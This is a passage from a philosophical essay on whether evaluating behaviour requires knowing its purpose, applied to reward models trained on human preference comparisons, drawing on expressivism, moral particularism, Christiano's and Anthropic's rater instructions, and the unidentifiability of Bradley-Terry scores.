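An attitude can respond to almost anything, so expressivism doesn't in itself require a purpose, but it does require a background sensibility. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), the expressivist Simon Blackburn describes a moral sensibility as a function that takes beliefs about a thing and returns an attitude towards it. A reward model has roughly this form. Two people with different sensibilities can agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about whether it was wrong. One might respond only to pain, and condemn kicking a dog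 whatever the kick is for. Another might respond to motives, as Hume did. He held that when we praise an action we are really praising the motive behind it, of which the action is only a sign. Someone with Hume's sensibility therefore needs to know what the agent was after.

According to fitting-attitude theories, which go back to Franz Brentano, something is good if it is fitting to favour it, and admirable if it is fitting to admire it. We may find it fitting to admire a widow's composure at a funeral without supposing that her composure was for anything, but we need a standard for when admiration is fitting.

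That standard is hard to state. Suppose a demon threatens to torture people unless I admire him. I have an excellent reason to admire him, but that doesn't make him admirable. Similarly, a bribe can give a rater a reason to prefer the route along the river without making it a better answer. We might try to exclude such reasons by asking what admiration is for. We could also just say that to admire someone is to see him as excellent, and that threats and bribes have no bearing on whether he is. Even if we did have to ask what admiration is for, that would be the purpose of the attitude, not of the behaviour being judged.

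### Does evaluation without purpose collapse into preference?

MacIntyre's claim that modern culture lost the idea of a human end is also a criticism of theories like these. In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, MacIntyre (2008) argues that questions about how to act have true answers only because human beings have an end by nature. Without the concept of such an end, moral judgements still sound like claims that are true or false but "in fact only function as expressions of attitude". He uses this to explain why people in modern moral arguments appeal to impersonal standards yet have no hope of convincing each other by reasoning.

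*After Virtue* describes emotivism as the view that moral judgements are "nothing but expressions of preference". MacIntyre rejects this as an account of what moral words mean. If moral judgements express approval, he argues, we can ask what kind of approval, and if the answer is "moral approval", the explanation is circular. But he thinks emotivism describes fairly well how people now use moral words. In *Some Problems of Alasdair MacIntyre's 'Emotivism Thesis'*, Olszynka takes him to be saying that people who can't persuade each other rationally end up using arguments as rhetorical tools.

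One expressivist reply is that "nothing but" leaves out the facts. A Gifford lecturer points out that an emotivist can agree that "that is a bare-faced lie" states that somebody deliberately gave a false impression, as well as condemning it. If nobody gave a false impression, the speaker is mistaken, however strongly he feels. Blackburn adds that an expressivist needn't think that people's approval could make cruelty right. Kicking a dog is wrong because of the pain it causes, and we can also condemn the attitude of anyone who thinks it would be fine if everybody approved.

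Allan Gibbard answers the charge of circularity in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his account, to call an act wrong is to accept norms under which it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. This definition doesn't use the word "moral", but it requires that we can say what guilt is without mentioning the belief that one has done wrong, and whether we can is disputed. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) examines the defences of emotivism then available and sides with MacIntyre.

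The concept of an end might not settle the arguments that worry MacIntyre. Kenneth McIntyre objects that MacIntyre never gives a satisfactory account of a single end that all human beings share, probably because there isn't one. People who agreed that there was one could still argue about what it is.

### A surgeon, an attacker and an actor

Suppose a person draws a knife across someone's abdomen and leaves a cut a few centimetres long. The person could be a surgeon removing an appendix, an attacker, or an actor in a murder scene who doesn't know that somebody has swapped the stage knife for a real one.

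Whether a cut is good depends on its purpose. A surgeon's cut should be in the right place and no longer than necessary, while an actor's stroke should look deadly and leave no mark, so even a neat cut is a failure on stage. Our view of the person depends on purpose too. We condemn the attacker, who meant to injure, and probably pity the actor, who meant only to pretend, although we would want to know whether the actor should have checked the knife.

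Whether the cut wronged the patient depends much more on her consent than on the surgeon's purpose. Suppose she understood her illness and refused the operation, and the surgeon put her to sleep and operated anyway. He has the same purpose as a surgeon whose patient agreed and may cure her just as well, but he has violated her right to decide what happens to her body. Now suppose she agreed and the surgeon cares only about his fee. His purpose is less admirable, but he doesn't wrong her by operating.

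A defender of the purpose claim can rightly point out that purpose is relevant to many verdicts about consent, because patients consent to an act under a description. Someone who agrees to have her appendix removed hasn't agreed to let the surgeon take a kidney and sell it, so we need to know what he was doing to know whether her consent covered it. But his purpose is relevant only because of what she agreed to. If she refused every operation, we can tell that he wronged her without knowing which one he had in mind.

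The harm an action does can also differ from the harm it was meant to do. Cicero, in *On the Nature of the Gods*, mentions Jason of Pherae, whose enemy's sword opened an abscess that his doctors had been unable to cure. The attacker helped him while trying to kill him. The actor's colleague, by contrast, is hurt by someone who meant her no harm, and her wound is as deep as one from an attacker would be.

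The purpose claim is therefore too strong if it covers every judgement of an action. To judge whether a cut was skilful, we need to know what it was for, and we often need to know this to decide how much to blame the person who made it. But we can sometimes tell that someone broke a promise, overrode a refusal or caused an injury without knowing what the action was for. Defenders could widen the claim to include the purposes of rules, concepts and attitudes. That would make it harder to refute, but it would no longer be about what the behaviour is for.

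## Can a standard be learned from examples without being stated?

Children learn what counts as rude largely by getting it wrong, and few of their parents could define rudeness. If people can learn a whole standard this way, they seem not to need an account of its purpose first. This is probably the strongest argument against the prior-account claim, and it bears on reward models because they also learn from cases.

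Other animals can learn without statements. The philosopher Paul Churchland points out in *Rules* that a rule in the literal sense needs a language to express it. Yet young wolves, baboons and chimpanzees learn to recognise a complex social order, and adults punish those that disturb it. The human case matters more, because a wolf that snaps at a cub may be reacting to the cub's behaviour rather than judging it.

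### Judging without principles

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that moral thought does not depend on principles and that people can judge well without them. He considers principles crutches at best. His opponents, called generalists, think moral thought needs principles.

Dancy's main argument is that the same feature can count in favour of one action, against another, and not at all in a third case. He calls this the holism of reasons, and begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to think it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. The drug removes my reason for thinking the thing is red, rather than merely outweighing it. Similarly, being illegal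 usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the act is a protest against the law it breaks.

This goes further than Ross, who allowed that other duties can outweigh a promise but thought a promise always gives us some reason to keep it. Dancy asks what happens if I have promised not to keep my next three promises. He also says that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this gives us no reason to do it.

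Generalists can reply that the exceptions follow rules too. Perhaps a promise counts unless it was forced or the promised act is immoral, and a longer list would cover the remaining cases. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) reports this reply, and it seems right that holism alone doesn't rule out a very complicated moral code. But Dancy needs only the weaker claim that a good judge doesn't have to work from such a code.

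Dancy compares what such a judge knows to knowing the word "and". Competent speakers understand both "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child playing downstairs in the middle of the night. He thinks they know a range of uses that share no core meaning. Similarly, a judge learns from experience what a feature might contribute, so she knows to look for it in a new case without assuming it must count the same way. For example, a local who gives good directions knows that a short route usually helps, but that it hardly matters to a visitor with an afternoon to fill and may be a drawback for someone who wants exercise.

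### Does learning require a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that nobody could learn a moral concept if this were a complete account. Their paper *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from how descriptive facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. If we then learn that breaking it saved a life, we change our minds. If we also learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

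Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument about learning roughly as follows:

1. After meeting enough examples, people can apply a moral word correctly to new cases.
2. They have met only finitely many examples, so they can't have learned the verdict on each case separately.
3. The best explanation is that they have latched onto something the cases have in common.
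4. What the cases have in common must lie in the descriptive facts, because moral words apply to things on account of how those things are.

The common feature can be complicated. Wittgenstein noticed that games seem to share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games may still share a disjunctive feature, such as having property F, G or H. They also don't require anybody to be able to say what it is. So even if their argument succeeds, it supports something closer to the implicit-background claim, not the prior-account claim, because the learner relies on a regularity that nobody has to state.

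Tsu doubts that there must be a common feature. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples, and typical features need not belong to every bird. People may also learn defaults, such as "birds fly", together with a sense of when these fail. And they apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu thinks a feature such as "being jadeite or nephrite", which one could say all jade shares, is trivial.

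These are good objections to the claim that every concept has a neat descriptive definition. They are weaker objections to the idea that learners depend on regularities, since typical features and defaults are regularities too. A disjunction that is useless as a moral principle may still be good for sorting. A program that had seen enough labelled stones could learn to recognise both kinds of jade, even though "jadeite or nephrite" explains nothing.

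Dancy himself replies, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), that we may well learn moral concepts from instances, but it doesn't follow that the instances must be similar in a way only a generalist could accept.

### How to continue a series

Even if there is a pattern in the examples, a learner has to find the right one. Suppose a teacher writes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and asks for the next number. Most people double the last one and say 32. But if you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make with one, two, three, four and five points is also 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With six points it is 31. In fact, the sixth number can be anything, because the formula

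$$a_n = 2^{n-1} + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)$$

gives the same first five numbers whatever value we choose for $c$. One of the brackets is zero each time. The sixth number is then $32 + 120c$. A longer list of examples would exclude some of these rules, but infinitely many others would always remain.

Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following suggests that the difficulty would remain even if the teacher stated the rule. He imagines a pupil who has learned to "add 2" and continues correctly as far as 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008, and believes he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil has to understand the explanation, and he learned its words from a limited number of examples too. An account of purpose has the same problem, because someone who is told that directions are for getting people to their destinations still has to recognise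 what counts as doing that.

People do mostly continue such series in the same way. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit traces our ability to follow rules to several ordinary practices. Repeated exposure can sensitise us to a class of things, as conditioning does in simpler animals. We also act together and teach each other, so when two people classify something differently, they can recognise that at least one of them is wrong. A reward model has something like this sensitivity, and its training penalises disagreement with the raters. But its tendencies come from its design and earlier training, so it may not continue from the examples as a person would.

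### A pattern that only some people can see

The English names of the numbers in the series 2, 3, 10, 12, 13, 20, 21 all begin with "t". An English speaker who says them aloud may notice this, but someone who looks only for an arithmetical rule will probably not find a sensible one.

The philosopher John McDowell thinks moral concepts are somewhat like this. The acts that competent speakers call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, and yet those speakers can go on to new cases. They can do so because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including interests, feelings, and a sense of what is funny or outrageous. On this view, a person who knows what to do is "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". (The comparison with the series is imperfect, because anybody can check how a number is spelled, whereas McDowell thinks there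 may be no such neutral fact about cruelty.)

Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they are acts of piety. He therefore wouldn't know that nursing a sick father, which looks nothing like dancing, is also filial piety.

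In Tsu's account of this view, the foreigner doesn't understand why people classify acts as they do. This reintroduces purpose, much as Kovesi did when he said that we form concepts to meet needs. But this is the purpose of the people who use the concept, which may differ from the purpose of the man who dances. A learner also doesn't have to understand that purpose before learning to apply the concept. A child can come to see the point of calling things pious while learning which things are pious.

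McDowell's claim can be weaker or stronger, depending on which of two views distinguished by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it expresses. The weaker view is that the meaning of a moral word contains no descriptive pattern. If only this is true, a program could still discover a pattern in the acts the word applies to, even one that no speaker had noticed. The stronger view is that those acts have no such pattern at all. If this is true, a program given only neutral descriptions should eventually go wrong on new kinds of case, however many correct verdicts it was trained on.

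In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) starts from the idea that humans need a shared form of life to learn properly from moral examples. He concludes that artificial agents are unlikely to become fully competent morally, though they may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less.

A language model's success wouldn't refute McDowell, however, because the text it learned from isn't neutral. The people who wrote it already shared the relevant concerns, and they used words such as "betray" and "grovel" that classify an act before anyone asks for a verdict. One could say that the model has learned from the written record of a form of life without taking part in it. Whether that is enough depends on how well what it learned carries over to unfamiliar cases.

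### Jack, Jill and 59 cases

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged Dancy about learning, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion by building some networks. They are mostly of historical interest now, but they are small enough that we can see exactly what their designer supplied.

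The network had 8 input units, 24 hidden units and a single output, plus 24 units for short-term memory. Guarini presented each case one phrase at a time. In each case, either Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, from one or more of six possible motives and with some of eight possible consequences. The correct output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. The network learned much better when he supplied verdicts on parts of a case as they came in than when he waited until the case was complete.

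Guarini gave the network no moral rule and no information about which cases were similar, but its internal values came to arrange the cases by similarity. For example, he had trained it to classify letting someone die in order to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible. The killing case ended up among the impermissible ones, but Guarini argues that by one measure of distance it was closer to the permissible cases. He compares this to how an argument by analogy can change people's minds about a case.

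Guarini doesn't think this supports Dancy. He thinks the best description of the network uses contributory standards, on which killing always counts against an act, though by varying amounts. That is closer to Ross's view than to holism. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) describes the network as structured by implicit reasons, which the network itself can't represent or communicate.

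The network is therefore a fairly clear example of a machine acquiring a standard that nobody stated. But Guarini chose the input vocabulary, which covered motives and consequences but not the weather or the colour of Jack's hair, so much of the background about which features might count was in place before training began. The input also included the agent's purpose, since it named motives, although nobody specified how motives matter.

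### Delphi

Liwei Jiang and colleagues made a much larger attempt to learn from judgements with Delphi, a program that answers moral questions in ordinary language. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they describe training it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had annotated the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues left them unchanged. Unlike Guarini, they didn't have to choose a short list of motives and consequences in advance, because the description of a situation could mention anything.

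Delphi may have learned partly from stated standards, because one of its datasets included social norms, which are general statements about what people should do, as well as judgements of particular acts. Another dataset placed its acts in short stories, which can show what somebody is trying to achieve. A crowdworker who sees only a brief description of an act will presumably imagine the usual reasons for doing it.

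One way to test what a program like this has learned is to add a purpose or a result to the description. The clause "if it makes everybody happy" is useful because it can be added to almost any act. Making everybody happy is a good reason to hold a street party but no reason to convict an innocent man. A judge who understands why happiness matters will treat the two cases differently, while a program that has only learned to associate cheerful words with approval may approve of both. In Dancy's terms, the program would treat the clause as counting the same way everywhere.

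Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a model of *descriptive* ethics because it models the moral judgements people make and doesn't lay down moral truths. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a moral judgement is inherently a claim about what ought to be so, and points out that Jiang and colleagues list "judge" as the last stage of a machine ethics system. The dispute resembles the one over the reporter and the good wicket. Delphi is trained to match what people said, but a user who asks about an act receives a sentence in the form of a verdict. Users would treat the sentence as a judgement because it looks like one, but its form doesn't show that the program has made a judgement.

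### Completing a pattern

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose that people often act by continuing patterns. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which samples a likely continuation of what has happened so far. They call this operation *predictive pattern completion*. Its definition includes no separate score for how good a continuation is, whereas a reward model exists to supply one.

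The theory allows for standards that nobody can state. People know how close to stand when talking to someone, and notice when a stranger stands too close, but they have no precise common rule for it. Leibo and colleagues call this an *implicit norm*, as opposed to explicit norms such as laws and proverbs. An implicit norm persists because people approve and disapprove of each other's behaviour in regular ways, which they can do without being aware of their reasons.

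Leibo and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone. Researchers once expected to have to write such common-sense exceptions into the reward. Leibo and colleagues say that a system built on a language model can instead be told to behave like a human janitor. If this works, it needs no list of rules. But "janitor" is one of the functional concepts MacIntyre had in mind, so the designer who gives no account of what cleaning is for has still supplied a role that already has a purpose.

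They also say that much of what communities find appropriate is arbitrary, even though shared norms help people live together. So the purpose may belong to the system of norms rather than to any particular rule. But norms can also stabilise bad behaviour. Someone who completes the pattern perfectly in a cruel community will do what is expected there, so we can't judge whether norms are good from an account of how people follow them.

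### What would success show?

Suppose a developer trains a program on ten thousand pairs of directions, each marked with the one a rater chose, and never states what directions are for. If the program's choices then match the raters' on almost every new pair, that would be strong evidence that the program doesn't need to be told the purpose first.

A defender of the prior-account claim could answer that the raters knew the purpose, but the raters may also have learned to judge directions from examples and put the purpose into words only later, if ever. A better defence is to drop the claim about learning and keep one about understanding, which the model's agreement with the raters doesn't refute. Somebody could learn to sort good hygrometers from bad ones by copying an expert and still, on Geach's view, not know what "good hygrometer" means.

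Nor would it show that no purpose was at work. Raters prefer short routes largely because visitors want to arrive soon, so the purpose helps to explain the pattern in their choices even if none of them mentions it. The program might have learned to favour whatever gets the visitor there soonest, or only to favour short routes. As with the number series, the same examples fit both, and more pairs of the same sort won't separate them. (Training on pairs leaves further room, since it fixes only the differences between scores.)

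The short route is no longer the best answer when it crosses a closed bridge, or when the visitor mentions that she has all afternoon. If the program changes its verdicts in the right way across many such cases, it has learned something about the visitor's purpose although nobody stated it, but if it keeps choosing the short route, it has learned a sign that usually accompanies good directions. Removing the prompt is a cruder test of the same kind.

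Some standards may have no purpose to find. A program could learn from examples how far apart strangers stand when they talk, and correctly pick out someone standing too close. If the exact distance is arbitrary, the program hasn't missed any purpose behind it.

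## Where does purpose enter the data?

A reward model trained on pairs of directions, in which raters marked the one they preferred, may never receive a statement of what directions are for. The raters may well have received one, because developers write instructions for them. If those instructions explain the purpose of directions, a reward model fitted to the raters' choices has used that explanation indirectly.

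Christiano and colleagues published their instructions in full, and their experiments are useful here because they had removed most other ways for purpose to enter the data. They wanted human choices to be the only guide to what the system ought to do, so they blacked out the score in every Atari game and the speedometer in a driving game. They also stopped episodes from ending when a simulated robot fell over, since an ending would have been a hint that falling was bad.

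### "Better things happen"

The contractors' basic task was to pick the clip in which "better things happen". That phrase gives a rater very little to go on because, in Geach's terms, it doesn't specify better as what. Each task had a guide that set the criteria. For Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, the guide defined one joint as the robot's centre. Contractors had to prefer the clip in which this centre moved to the right, and to count moving left as worse than standing still. If the two robots were about equal on this, the higher one won. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed to the right was the tiebreaker. So a robot that shuffles to the right on its belly beats one that stands tall without moving under the Hopper guide, but loses to it under the Ant guide.

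Some entries also covered how a task should be done. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. The contractors had to prefer an arm that stayed at a moderate distance throughout the clip to one that was close for part of it and far away for the rest. The aim of getting close doesn't settle that choice, which is a case of what von Wright called the subjective setting of a purpose.

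None of these entries explains why a robot should move to the right. A contractor could apply the Hopper guide perfectly without knowing what the movement was for. The researchers' purpose was to see whether their method could recover a reward they had hidden, but they gave the contractors a ranking of features instead. The robot tasks therefore support the implicit-background claim, although the background here is unusually explicit. They give less support to the claim that a judge must know the purpose.

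The Atari instructions came closer to conveying a purpose. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each game for five minutes first, and warned them that short clips often don't show what a game is about. But they also told contractors to ignore how the player had got into its situation, so that a clip counted the same whether the player had one life left or three. If the player was already dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat it as average play. MacIntyre thought we identify an action by its place in a history, but these raters could judge a clip without the history of the match, as long as they knew the point of the game.

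### Overtaking in Enduro

Enduro is a driving game, and Christiano and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for it. One asked raters to favour passing as many cars as possible and not being passed. The other, for what they called "even mode", asked them to favour staying level with other cars, and allowed that an empty road was acceptable too. The same clips come out differently:

| What the clip shows | Instruction to pass cars | Instruction to stay level |
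|---|---|---|
| The driver overtakes two cars | Good | Bad |
| The driver keeps level with another car | No particular credit | Good |
| Another car overtakes the driver | Bad | Bad |
| No other cars are in sight | No particular credit | Acceptable |

Suppose 100 raters compare the clip of overtaking with the clip of keeping level. Under the first instruction, 90 of them choose overtaking and 10 slip up or disagree. To predict a probability of 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model has to score the overtaking clip higher by $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2. Now suppose equally careful raters see the same two clips under the second instruction, and 90 of them choose keeping level. The overtaking clip must then score about 2.2 *lower*. The reversal works for any number of pairs, because

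$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-((-r_A) - (-r_B))}}$$

If a second group reverses every choice the first group made, a set of scores that fits the first group will fit the second exactly as well once the signs are changed. A policy trained on the first group's reward model would race past everyone, while one trained on the second group's would keep pace with them, and nothing in the clips shows which model is right.

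The two Enduro instructions are only partly opposed, since both count being overtaken as bad. Christiano and colleagues trained a driver under each instruction, though not on identical clips. The driver trained by contractors following the ordinary instruction did about as well as a standard learning algorithm with access to the game's score. For even mode, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. After roughly 1,300 comparisons, the car stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

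The game's purpose is to pass cars, and a contractor could learn that by playing it. The experiment's designers wanted the car to stay level with the others for their own reasons. A rater who knew only the game's purpose would have judged the even-mode clips competently by that standard but got many of them backwards.

### Letting crowdworkers decide what is helpful

A developer could try to avoid all this by telling raters as little as possible. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic partly took this approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They said their goal was not to define "helpful" or "harmless". They largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions, and chose conversation as the task in part because it is so familiar.

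Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write messages to an AI assistant and choose between two replies at every turn. In the helpfulness version of the task, people asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other version, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply. The core dataset contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Being chosen counts in a reply's favour in the helpfulness data and against it in the red-teaming data, so the developer has to know which question the crowdworker was answering.

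Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance when tested on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm should be right about half the time. One that does much worse regularly prefers the wrong reply, presumably because the most obliging answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. This resembles the Enduro reversal, but the evidence is less clean because the conversations differed as well as the questions. Models trained on both collections learned to favour help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones, so one score can reflect two standards, at least when the conversation shows which of them matters.

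Relying on intuition seems to have left much of the background unstated rather than removing it, though less was unstated than one might think. The question already named a quality on which to compare the replies. Bai and colleagues also told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", which rules out counting a comforting falsehood as help. In a linked page of fuller instructions, they asked for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. They distinguished a person describing a painful situation, who may want sympathy, from a person with a practical question, who wants a short answer. They also judged example replies. If somebody asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost, a reply that quotes exactly $317 is terrible, because the assistant has no way of knowing the price, while a rough estimate with a warning is good.

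The crowdworkers also brought their own purposes, which no instruction could have stated for them. They had written the requests, so they knew what they wanted from the replies.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The two groups may have had different ideas of helpfulness, or the researchers may have agreed less because they were judging answers to other people's questions. But people are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the disagreement at Anthropic may have been noise.

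There was probably some shared standard underneath. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers. A plausible explanation is that fitting thousands of choices averages out individual lapses. (The sample was only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was a poor one.)

Crowdworkers also didn't always apply the standard they were given. They were told to reward honesty, but often preferred replies with broken web links. Checking a link takes effort, and a reply with links looks more helpful than one without.

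### Rater guidelines since 2025

Commercial instructions to raters now go far beyond a single sentence about what is better. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data work out intricate written instructions with the vendor, covering corner cases and priorities. Little of this is public, and he notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Research papers therefore give only a partial picture, and the studies they report vary widely in how much instruction raters received.

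*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is near the minimal end, since participants were told only to judge "purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". The 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The participant knew what "them" referred to, but an outside rater would have had to guess. Even given the query, both answers and the same personal information, the language model GPT-5.2 predicted clear preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. It also chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did. Despite the short instruction, the raters were still judging against a background, because they knew things about what they wanted that the researchers' records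 didn't contain. This is an instance of hidden context.

At the other extreme, *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes showing raters the search query, an analysis of the searcher's intent and a set of reference notes, so that they base their judgements on accurate information "rather than annotator intuition". The policy model writes the analysis of intent, so raters judge answers partly against a system's guess about the user's purpose. If the guess is wrong, even careful raters may approve an answer that fits the guess but not what the user wanted.

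A rating form can also specify which features count. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters choose between two responses and mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits information relevant to the task. Only the judgment about omissions depends directly on what the response is for. Leaking a secret can wrong someone even when it serves the task well, so the form combines a standard based on purpose with something more like a duty.

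*Omni-Reward* (2025) comes closest to the order that the prior-account claim requires. Annotators first wrote criteria for each case, and then three of them independently chose between the responses by those criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the cases because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted, so written criteria didn't settle every comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some pairs remained ambiguous or dependent on context even with trained annotators and structured protocols, but that reward models improved substantially when their data came from clear protocols.

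We can't tell from that improvement how raters use the instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow the preferences they are given or "their innate values".

### Do instructions only speed up learning?

Someone could accept all of this and still think it shows very little, because raters might have worked out what to look for without instructions, which would then only save time.

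Some of the 2017 results fit this view. On the Ant task, human choices taught the robot better than choices computed from the task's real reward, apparently because the instruction to prefer upright robots gave it a useful intermediate goal. In ordinary Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which helped because an untrained agent driving at random rarely passes one. In both cases the benchmark had already fixed what counted as success, and the human guidance helped the system achieve it.

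By contrast, raters needed the even-mode instruction because they couldn't have learned from Enduro clips alone that the designers wanted the car to stay level with the other cars. More comparisons under the ordinary instruction would only increase the model's confidence that overtaking was good.

The objector might reply that even mode is an odd case and that raters who already know the goal need no further guidance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They taught every participant the same scoring rules for a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. In one version, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then compared short stretches of driving.

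A rater who knows the rules can still reasonably compare two clips either by the points scored in them or by the quality of the decisions. If one vehicle spends three moves driving directly away from the destination and picks up a coin, while another spends three moves driving towards it, the first has scored −2 and the second −3. The first is ahead on points, but it now has to drive back, and will finish five points behind if both drive perfectly from there on.

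Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards each way of judging paths. Showing participants the relevant figure for each path, even without telling them to use it, shifted their choices significantly in both directions, as did training them to calculate it. Rewording the question, originally "Which path do you prefer?", had a significant effect only in some settings. When participants trained on one game and then judged another, only the training to add up points carried over. The researchers suspect that the other, harder calculation tired people out. They checked whether participants had simply learned the scoring rules better, and concluded that this didn't explain the results.

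So instructions can change what raters judge even when everybody knows the goal. The effect on the learned reward was more mixed, and part of it supports the objection. When participants saw the points for each path, their reward models led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did, except with the largest training sets, where the control group caught up. Showing the points does seem to have reduced the data needed rather than changed the end result.

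How much an instruction to raters matters depends on how many standards they might otherwise have used. When raters judge directions to the post office, there may be only one or two sensible standards, so a developer could probably leave the instruction out. Raters may also have their own aims for the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

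## What do comparisons between behaviours leave undetermined?

Even if the instructions were clear, every rater followed them, and the developer could collect unlimited comparisons, some questions about the reward model's scores would have no answer, because very different scores would explain the raters' choices equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when no amount of a given kind of data could determine it. Comparisons leave unidentified several things a judge would need to know to say how good a behaviour is, or what somebody wanted it for.

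### Scores for different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the reply. If we add $c(x)$ to every score, then

$$[r(x, y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + c(x)] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

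Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices or the training loss, because the amount cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The amount can be different for each prompt.

Suppose a second visitor asks which bus goes to the airport. Replies P and Q both invent a bus that doesn't exist, but P is at least clearly written. Raters prefer A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, and P to Q equally often. All three of these sets of scores fit their choices:

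| | A (direct route) | B (river route) | P (invented bus, clear) | Q (invented bus, unclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second set | 2 | 1 | 102 | 101 |
| Third set | 2 | 1 | −5 | −6 |

In the second set, the reply that invents a bus scores 100 points more than the reply that gives correct directions. In the third set it scores 7 points less, and both bus replies score below zero. The raters' choices fit each set equally well. Pairwise training does not determine a zero point or how replies to different prompts compare, so a score below zero does not show that a reply is bad.

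This does no harm if the developer only wants to train a policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy. The usual training objective rewards high scores but penalises the policy for drifting from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the factor for every reply to that prompt by the same number, which the rescaling cancels. Developers often choose an offset by convention, for example by shifting the scores so that their average is zero.

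The free amount does matter to a developer who wants to pick the best replies from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study this use of reward models and find that training on ratings as well as differences helps. A rating is a number that the rater gives to a single reply. Suppose a rater gives A, B, P and Q ratings of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and training penalises the squared difference between score and rating. The second set of scores now incurs a very large penalty, and only the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 incur none. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this penalty into two parts. One depends on differences within a prompt, and the other fixes $c(x)$ by comparing the prompt's average score with its average rating.

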